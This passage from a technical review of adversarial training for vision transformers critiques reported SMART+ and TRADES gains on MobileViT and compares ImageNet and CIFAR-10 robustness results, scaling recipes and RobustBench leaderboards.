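- The attack starts from random noise with a variance of 0.01. For pixel values between 0 and 1, that is a standard deviation of about 25 brightness levels, while the budget is only 2 levels. Projection would push more than nine tenths of the values to the edge of the budget whatever the gradient is.

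### The MobileViT results for SMART+ and TRADES

These are the CIFAR-10 results next to the stabilised baseline, in per cent. The SMART+ columns give accuracy under attack after training with 1, 3 and 10 iterations:

| Model | Baseline, PGD-10 | SMART+, 1 | SMART+, 3 | SMART+, 10 | TRADES, clean | TRADES, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-s | 47.59 | 34.15 | 65.77 | 20.12 | 92.38 | 81.29 |
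| MobileViT-xs | 43.14 | 30.07 | 63.14 | 17.86 | 89.25 | 78.32 |
| MobileViT-xxs | 39.02 | 26.54 | 61.21 | 14.23 | 86.03 | 75.94 |

On MobileViT-s, SMART+ with three iterations beats the baseline by 18 points, and TRADES beats it by 34. Huang and colleagues attribute both gains to better decision boundaries.

The results depend strongly on the number of iterations, which is a reason to doubt them. The paper attributes the poor result at ten iterations to perturbed images leaving the permitted region and the model overfitting to them. But its algorithm projects every image back into that region after each step, so the images cannot end up outside it. Ten-step attacks are also standard in adversarial training and caused no such failure in the baseline.

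Another possibility is that the test used as many attack steps as the training. With steps of 0.4/255, three steps from the clean image can change a pixel by at most 1.2/255, while ten steps can use the whole budget of 2/255. A stronger test would explain why accuracy falls between three and ten iterations, but not why it rises between one and three.

The TRADES results come from a model trained with PGD-10. Training with PGD-5 gave MobileViT-s 89.75% clean accuracy and 77.91% under attack, so the stronger training attack raised both, although a stronger attack normally lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Clean accuracy with TRADES was also 9 points above the 83.29% listed for the baseline, whereas none of the six transformers with warm-ups gained even 1 point from TRADES.

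### Three models, three budgets

The baseline uses a budget of 8/255, and SMART+ uses 2/255. Huang and colleagues don't give the budget or the value of $\beta$ for the TRADES results. They did not run AutoAttack on any of the adversarially trained models.

A difference of 6 brightness levels in the attack's perturbation limit is enough to account for the whole 18-point gain of SMART+ on MobileViT-s. Xu and colleagues trained a CNN with plain adversarial training, and the same model scored 26 points higher under AutoAttack at 2/255 than at 8/255.

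SMART+ may even have done worse than the baseline. MobileViT-s lost 35.7 points between the clean images and the attack at 8/255, or about 4.5 points per brightness level. Linear interpolation puts the baseline at roughly 74% at 2/255, 9 points above SMART+. The baseline's real accuracy there was probably higher, because the CNN of Xu and colleagues lost accuracy more slowly over the first two levels than over the rest. The estimate of 74% assumes that the listed clean accuracy belongs to the adversarially trained baseline, and the comparison assumes that the SMART+ test used the stated budget.

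A similar check suggests that the TRADES results used a small perturbation budget. MobileViT-s's accuracy was 11 points lower under attack than on clean images. The CNN that Xu and colleagues trained with TRADES lost 5 points at 2/255, 12 at 4/255 and 29 at 8/255, so MobileViT-s's drop would be normal at a budget slightly below 4/255. A weak attack or gradient masking could also produce that drop at 8/255, and we can't distinguish these explanations without AutoAttack.

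If the budget really was 8/255, a model with 5.5 million parameters would be about 28 points more robust under PGD than an 85-million-parameter ViT-B trained with the TRADES loss and both warm-ups. Enlarging the images makes this even less likely. A 256 × 256 image has 64 times as many values as the original, and an attacker who perturbs the image after resizing can change each of them separately. With bilinear resizing, that attacker could reproduce the effect of any perturbation of the small image and would have many more to choose from.

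Huang and colleagues also ran a trained model on a phone. For one image attacked with PGD-5, the ordinary model's top prediction was "spider web", while the adversarially trained model correctly predicted "kite" with a confidence of 0.82. CIFAR-10 has neither class, so this model must have used different labels from those in the accuracy tests. The demonstration shows that a phone can run the model, but it provides no evidence about the losses.

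### What a matched test would need

A fair comparison would train the same pre-trained MobileViT-s with plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART and SMART+, changing only the loss. Image size, augmentation, optimiser, number of epochs, clipping, unfreezing, and the training attack and its budget of 8/255 would stay the same. SMART+ would need two extra runs, one with only the regulariser and one with only the proximal step, because its moving average could improve robustness by itself.

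The researchers would choose $\beta$ and the number of iterations on held-out training images, then run AutoAttack on the full test set at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Testing every model at every budget would show how much of the 18-point and 34-point gains remains, and whether a loss improves robustness at all budgets or only trades clean accuracy for robustness at the largest one.

Repeated runs would matter more here than in the original study. On the other transformers, TRADES added about 1 point once training was stable, and with a single run per loss, random variation could easily hide a difference that small or produce a false one.

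## Large-scale training runs and public leaderboards

The 1-point gain from TRADES comes from models trained for 40 epochs on 50,000 small images. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, reported accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 38.6% in 2022 to 71.0% in 2024, and clean accuracy rose too. Large runs can reveal effects that small ablations miss, such as when a larger model helps only if there are more training images. But they are so expensive that researchers rarely repeat them with a single setting changed, which makes it hard to tell which change improved accuracy.

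### ImageNet results from 2021 to 2024

In 2021 it was unclear whether transformers could be adversarially trained on ImageNet. *RobustART* (2021) reports that a ViT-B/16 with heavy augmentation did not converge under standard PGD training, although a milder scheme with a budget of 0.5/255 worked. A year later, Mo and colleagues' Swin-B had slightly higher robust accuracy than the best CNN they compared it with, a WideResNet-50-2 (38.61% vs. 38.14%), and much higher clean accuracy (74.36% vs. 68.46%).

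Two later projects had far more computation. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, changed the first layers of the model and the training recipe. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained on more than a billion images from the web, using a framework they call AdvXL. The table puts their best models next to others from the same period, with accuracies in per cent:

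| Year | Model | Images seen | Compute | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Swin-B | 13 million | – | 74.36 | 38.61 |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 141 million | 0.5 | 73.76 | 47.60 |
| 2023 | ViT-B + convolutional stem | 320 million | 1.7 | 76.30 | 54.66 |
| 2023 | Swin-B | 384 million | 2.4 | 76.16 | 56.16 |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-B + convolutional stem (CNN) | 320 million | 2.0 | 75.18 | 56.28 |
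| 2023 | Swin-L | 384 million | 5.3 | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| 2024 | ViT-g/14, AdvXL | 5.2 billion | 63.4 | 83.9 | 71.0 |

An image counts once for every epoch in which it is used for training. Compute is in units of $10^{19}$ floating-point operations and excludes any pre-training on clean images. The figures for XCiT-L12 and ViT-B are calculated from model size, number of images and attack steps. These results are historical, and newer models may have beaten the 2024 record.

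The two Swin-B models have the same architecture, dataset and perturbation budget, but the later one's robust accuracy is 17.6 points higher. It trained for 300 epochs instead of ten, with a different recipe. This gap is larger than AdvXL's 11.4-point lead over the best earlier model.

### A convolutional stem and clean pre-training

Singh and colleagues replaced the ViT's patch embedding with a convolutional stem of four small layers that each halve the width and height. A side of 224 pixels shrinks to 112, 56, 28 and then 14, so the transformer still receives 196 (14 × 14) vectors. The stem adds under a million parameters to ViT-S. Singh and colleagues also designed a two-layer version for ConvNeXt, whose patches are only 4 × 4 pixels.

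The baseline runs started from random weights and lasted 50 epochs, with two attack steps per update and random cropping as the only augmentation. Singh and colleagues then added three more changes one after another. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Training | ViT-S, clean | ViT-S, robust | ViT-S + stem, clean | ViT-S + stem, robust | ConvNeXt-T + stem, clean | ConvNeXt-T + stem, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
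| Baseline | 61.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 34.4 | 64.2 | 37.6 |
| + clean pre-training | 66.8 | 39.1 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 69.1 | 42.2 |
| + heavy augmentation | 65.2 | 39.2 | 69.9 | 44.0 | 69.1 | 47.5 |
| + 300 epochs | 69.2 | 44.0 | 72.5 | 48.1 | 72.7 | 49.5 |

Pre-training helped most, even though it used the same ImageNet-1K images as the adversarial training that followed. Starting from ImageNet-21K weights gave no further benefit. The models with a stem had an extra 100 epochs of clean training because no pre-trained weights existed for them, which may explain part of their larger gain at this step. The stem itself still helps, adding 2.6 points to ViT-S when trained from random weights.

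Heavy augmentation added 5 points to the ConvNeXt but nothing to the ViT-S at 50 epochs. Debenedetti and colleagues had found that heavy augmentation lowers robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues confirmed that it can make training from random weights fail, as it did for their ConvNeXt, which trained well from pre-trained weights. They argue that ViTs need longer training to benefit from augmentation. However, the ablation has no 300-epoch run with light augmentation, so the ViT-S's final gain of 4 to 5 points may come from longer training alone.

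A stronger training attack explains little of the improvement. Increasing the number of attack steps from one to two raised the ConvNeXt's robust accuracy from 46.4% to 47.5% after 50 epochs, and increasing it from two to three raised the 300-epoch result from 49.5% to 50.2%.

### Two-stage training on a billion images

AdvXL saves computation by doing most of its training on smaller images with fewer attack steps. The first stage uses 112 × 112 pixel images and one PGD step per attack, while the second uses 224 × 224 pixel images and three steps. The smaller images have a quarter as many patches, and one attack step plus the weight update takes half as many passes through the network as three steps plus the update. An image in the first stage therefore takes about an eighth as much computation as one in the second. On ImageNet-1K, the first stage covers 256 million images and the second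 covers 38 million.

Wang and colleagues tested this design on ViT-B with PGD-20. After the first stage alone, the model had 68.5% clean and 39.3% robust accuracy. The second stage raised these to 73.0% and 52.5%. Using three attack steps in the first stage, as in the second, did not change robust accuracy, but reducing the second stage to one step lowered it to 50.6%. A weak attack is evidently enough for most of the training, which is consistent with the warm-ups that use a weaker attack in the first epochs.

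Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL trains on them with CLIP's text encoder, which turns each caption into a vector. The encoder stays frozen. The image model learns to output a vector $h^I_i$ that matches its own caption $h^T_i$ better than the other captions in the batch:

$$-\log\frac{\exp(h^I_i\cdot h^T_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(h^I_i\cdot h^T_j/\tau)}$$

The full loss averages this term with a similar one that compares each caption with all the images. Suppose there are two captions, the temperature $\tau$ is 0.05, and the image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with the other. The correct caption then gets a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. If an attack makes the two similarities equal, the probability falls to 50% and the loss rises to 0.69. Adversarial training updates the image model to keep the loss low under such attacks.

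These are the main scaling results, in per cent, with compute in the same units as before:

| Model | Largest dataset | Images seen | Compute | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 0.29 billion | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 0.29 billion | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 0.29 billion | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 0.29 billion | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
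| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 0.83 billion | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 0.83 billion | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.6 billion | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.2 billion | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

For ViT-L, replacing ImageNet-1K with the more varied ImageNet-21K raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points with the same training compute. Showing the model nearly three times as many images added another 2.2 points. Going from ViT-L to ViT-H gained only 0.2 points on ImageNet-1K but 2.2 on ImageNet-21K, so anyone who experimented only on ImageNet-1K would have wrongly concluded that model size hardly matters.

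The largest gain in the table is the 6-point rise in robust accuracy from the ViT-L trained on LAION-400M to the ViT-H trained on DataComp-1B. It is also the hardest to explain, because the model, dataset, number of images, image size and number of attack steps all changed.

The final ViT-g/14 has a billion parameters and took about 12 times as much compute as the earlier Swin-L. Compared with a ViT-H that had the same final training, it used 60% more compute and gained 1.2 points of robust accuracy, with no gain in clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues estimate that training at this scale takes thousands of chip-days. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) later adversarially pre-trained a CLIP model on DataComp-1B in three stages, the last of which used 336 × 336-pixel images and four attack steps.

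### Dropping patches to save computation

A ViT can process any number of patches, so leaving some out reduces the computation needed for both the attack and the weight update. In a ViT-Base block, only about 4% of the calculations compare patches with one another. The rest apply to each patch separately, so halving the number of patches saves slightly more than half of the computation.

*Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* reduces computation with attention-guided patch dropping. Self-attention already computes how much each patch contributes to the others. During adversarial training, the method drops the patch vectors that receive the least attention and passes the rest to the next layer. For example, if every block passes on 90% of its vectors, the last of 12 blocks receives only 31% of the original vectors, and the whole model needs about 60% of the usual computation.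 A possible weakness is that the later layers are trained on few perturbed background patches, which an attacker can still use at test time.

AdvXL's ablations do not include attention-guided dropping, but they do show that it matters which patches remain. These are ViT-B results on ImageNet-1K, all after a second stage at full resolution, in per cent:

| First stage | Compute in the first stage | Clean | PGD-20 |
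|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 100% | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| Random patches removed | 25% | 67.3 | 46.5 |
| One large block kept | 25% | 70.6 | 49.3 |
| Image shrunk | 25% | 73.0 | 52.5 |

Keeping one connected block was nearly 3 points more robust than keeping random patches, probably because a block is more likely to contain a recognisable object. Using attention to choose the patches could work better still. But shrinking the image was more robust than keeping either a block or random patches, and it requires no choice because it keeps the whole scene in less detail.

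### Transformers and CNNs at different scales

Whether a convolutional network or a vision transformer is more robust seems to depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues measured 51.33% accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet-50-2 and 44.88% for a Swin-S. On Imagenette, which has larger images, the Swin-S scored 73.80% and the WideResNet 62.00%.

On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues found that the CNN outperformed the vision transformer, but the gap narrowed as they improved the recipe. After 50 epochs with the standard patches, ViT-B reached 50.02% and ConvNeXt-B 54.34%. With convolutional stems and 250 epochs, ViT-B reached 54.66% and ConvNeXt-B 56.14%.

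In AdvXL, ViT overtook ConvNeXt at larger scale. ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 1.7 points under PGD-20 on ImageNet-1K, but with LAION-400M, ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L 62.2% to 58.5%. Wang and colleagues chose their settings in experiments with a ViT, however, so a recipe designed for ConvNeXt might narrow this gap. They could not include Swin without changing its design, because its last layers reduce a small image to a feature map smaller than one attention window.

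### Diffusion-generated images for CIFAR-10

If transformers mainly lack data, extra images should help them on CIFAR-10 too. Wu, Song and colleagues tested this in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using 50 million images from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new ones. Each training batch was 80% generated images and 20% real ones.

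Their ViTs cut the 32 × 32 images into patches of 2 × 2 pixels, which gives 256 patches. Training used TRADES with ten attack steps and Lion, an optimiser that works from the signs of the gradients. The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, in per cent:

| Model | Parameters | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
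| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.94 |

The abstract gives the last figure as 74.97% and reports a 3.9-point lead over the previous best model, a modified WideResNet with 71.07%. Most of that lead comes from training five times as long. When each model trains for 2,000 epochs, ViT-L/2 leads the WideResNet by 1.1 points and ViT-B/2 leads it by 0.2. The sampling error is about 0.9 points, so ViT-B/2 is best described as equally robust with a third of the parameters.

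A fairer comparison for the longest run, ViT-L/2, is a WideResNet-94-16 that also trained for 10,000 epochs, on 300 million generated images of higher quality. The WideResNet reached 73.71% robust accuracy, 1.2 points below ViT-L/2, and its clean accuracy was 2.1 points lower. On CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 and WideResNet-70-16 had nearly equal robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs (42.74% and 42.67%), but the ViT's clean accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Overall, the evidence that ViTs have higher clean accuracy at similar robustness is stronger than the evidence that they are more robust.

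Wu and colleagues also varied the share of generated images in shorter runs with ViT-B/2. With real images only, the model had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% under 40-step PGD. With 90% generated images, it had 94.40% and 73.77%. Generated images alone did almost as well, with 94.41% and 73.56%. Training for 1,000 epochs on 50,000 real images makes robust overfitting likely, and the researchers used the last checkpoint. A shorter run on real images would therefore probably have narrowed the 17-point difference.

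An epoch in these experiments must mean 50,000 images, because 2,000 passes through all 50 million would take far too long. At the reported speeds on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, training with epochs of that size takes about 2.6 hours for ViT-B/2 (2,000 epochs) and about 43 hours for ViT-L/2 (10,000 epochs).

The optimiser results contradict the earlier advice to use SGD. ViT-B/2 reached 75.06% clean accuracy with SGD and 94.35% with Lion. However, Wu and colleagues took the SGD learning rate from the WideResNet recipe, and a lower one might have worked.

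### RobustBench in May 2026

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank models by robust accuracy and offer most of them for download. These were the top entries for l-infinity attacks in a copy of the download tables dated 22 May 2026, in per cent:

| Rank | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Clean | Robust | ImageNet, 4/255 | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | Swin-L (MIMIR) | 78.62 | 59.68 |
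| 2 | WideResNet-94-16 (MeanSparse) | 93.60 | 73.10 | Swin-L | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11 | 71.59 | Swin-L (MeanSparse) | 78.80 | 58.92 |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 | ConvNeXtV2-L + Swin-L | 81.48 | 58.50 |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02 | 58.48 |

The top five models on CIFAR-10 are all CNNs, and the best transformer, XCiT-L12, ranks 43rd with 57.58%. On ImageNet, the top three are transformers and the fourth combines a transformer with a CNN. The top five ImageNet models are within 1.2 points of each other, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.4 points for 5,000 test images, so their order is not reliable.

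These tables lag behind the research. Their newest entries date from 2024, and they omit AdvXL and the ViTs of Wu and colleagues, although both have higher reported robust accuracy than the top-ranked models. As of August 2025, the code had last been changed on 31 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

Croce and colleagues list normally trained versions of only two of these architectures, both CNNs. ResNet-50 has 76.52% clean accuracy on ImageNet with normal training and 64.02% in its most robust version. WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with normal training and 92.44% with adversarial training on generated images, but the normally trained model was not trained on those images.

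There is no such reference for Swin-L. The nearest transformer comparison is the normally trained ViT-S/16 that Shao and colleagues attacked, which had 77.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues' adversarially trained ViT-S had 69.2% clean accuracy, or 72.6% with a convolutional stem.

### Budgets and norms not used in training

A model trained at one perturbation budget keeps some robustness at larger ones. The ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, trained at 4/255, had 75.9% clean accuracy, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. XCiT-L12, trained at 8/255 from the start, had lower accuracy both at that budget (28.7%) and on clean images (69.2%). When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their ConvNeXt-B at 8/255 for 25 epochs, its robust accuracy at that budget rose to 33.2% and its clean accuracy fell to 71.7%.

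Attacks in other norms can make changes that the model never saw in training. An l1 budget limits the sum of all changes. With the usual budget of 75 and pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker can turn 25 black pixels white. An l2 budget limits the square root of the summed squares. With a budget of 2, an attacker can change 400 values by 0.1 each, which is about six times the l-infinity limit of 4/255. AutoAttack results for models trained only against l-infinity attacks, in per cent:

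| Model | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, 2 | l1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 41.78 | 46.20 | 22.72 |
| ViT-S | 44.04 | 37.52 | 15.12 |
| ViT-S + stem | 48.08 | 50.40 | 26.68 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.60 | 38.02 | 14.88 |
| ConvNeXt-T + stem | 49.46 | 48.42 | 24.52 |
| ViT-B + stem | 54.66 | 56.30 | 32.06 |
| ConvNeXt-B + stem | 56.14 | 49.12 | 23.34 |
| ViT-g/14, AdvXL | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

The convolutional stem improved ConvNeXt-T by less than a point under the l-infinity attack but by about 10 points under each of the other two attacks. Singh and colleagues have no explanation for the gap. ViT-B was slightly less robust than ConvNeXt-B in l-infinity, the norm used for training, but 7 to 9 points more robust in the other two norms. A ranking by l-infinity accuracy alone would not show these differences.

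Image size complicates comparisons in the l2 and l1 norms. Testing a ConvNeXt-L at 320 × 320 pixels instead of 224 × 224 raised its l2 accuracy from 47.0% to 56.2% and its l1 accuracy from 22.2% to 33.8%. The total budget stayed the same while the number of pixels doubled, so the attacker could change each pixel less. When Singh and colleagues increased the l2 budget in proportion to image width, the gain almost disappeared. If AdvXL was also tested at the 336 × 336 pixels used in its final training, its l2 and l1 figures are not comparable with those of the other models in the table. Its reported leads of 14.2 points in l2 and 12.9 points in l1 are fairer because they are measured against the ConvNeXt-L at 320 × 320.

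Some attacks fall outside all of these budgets. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tests adversarially trained CLIP models with universal perturbations, each of which works on many different images. The models resisted l-infinity perturbations but remained vulnerable to l2 perturbations and to adversarial patches, which can change a small area of the image by any amount. Adversarially trained models can also do worse than normally trained ones on foggy images, although adversarial training helps on average across different kinds of image corruption. In an example from Croce and colleagues with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in heavy artificial fog, a normally trained CNN had 74.4% accuracy and three adversarially trained ones had 22.0% to 38.8%.

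### How much the loss contributes at scale

The large gains on ImageNet came without boundary-oriented losses. Singh and colleagues used cross-entropy on adversarial examples throughout. Robust accuracy rose by 16.3 points from the ViT-S baseline to the final model with a stem. Pre-training added 9.9 points, longer training 4.1 and the stem 2.6, while heavy augmentation lowered robust accuracy by 0.3 points. These contributions depend on the order in which the changes are made; in the final recipe, for example, the stem adds 4.1 points. AdvXL also used plain adversarial training, with cross-entropy or the caption-matching loss.

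The best CIFAR-10 recipes use TRADES, but results with this loss vary widely with the training data. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES in 2019 at 53.08% robust accuracy. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES in 2023 reached 67.31%, using 20 million generated images and 2,400 epochs.

With 50 million generated images, the weight of the TRADES penalty also matters much less. Wu and colleagues varied $\beta$ for ViT-B/2, with these results in per cent:

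| $\beta$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.21 | 94.35 | 94.07 | 93.39 | 93.07 |
| AutoAttack | 71.22 | 71.31 | 71.06 | 70.98 | 70.69 |

Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 2 points without making the model more robust. In the original TRADES experiments on a ResNet-18, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.4 points. More data may therefore provide some of the robustness that the penalty provides on a small dataset, although the two experiments also differ in architecture and training length.

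The contribution of stabilisers is harder to separate because pre-training is itself a stabiliser. ConvNeXt failed to train with heavy augmentation when it started from random weights. Pre-training made this augmentation usable, and it then added 5 points. The larger gains from augmentation and longer training might not have been possible without a stable start.

It remains an open question whether TRADES still improves on plain adversarial training at this scale. Answering it would require training the same ViT on the same 50 million images with the plain method. A 2,000-epoch run of ViT-B/2 would take less than three hours on Wu and colleagues' cluster.
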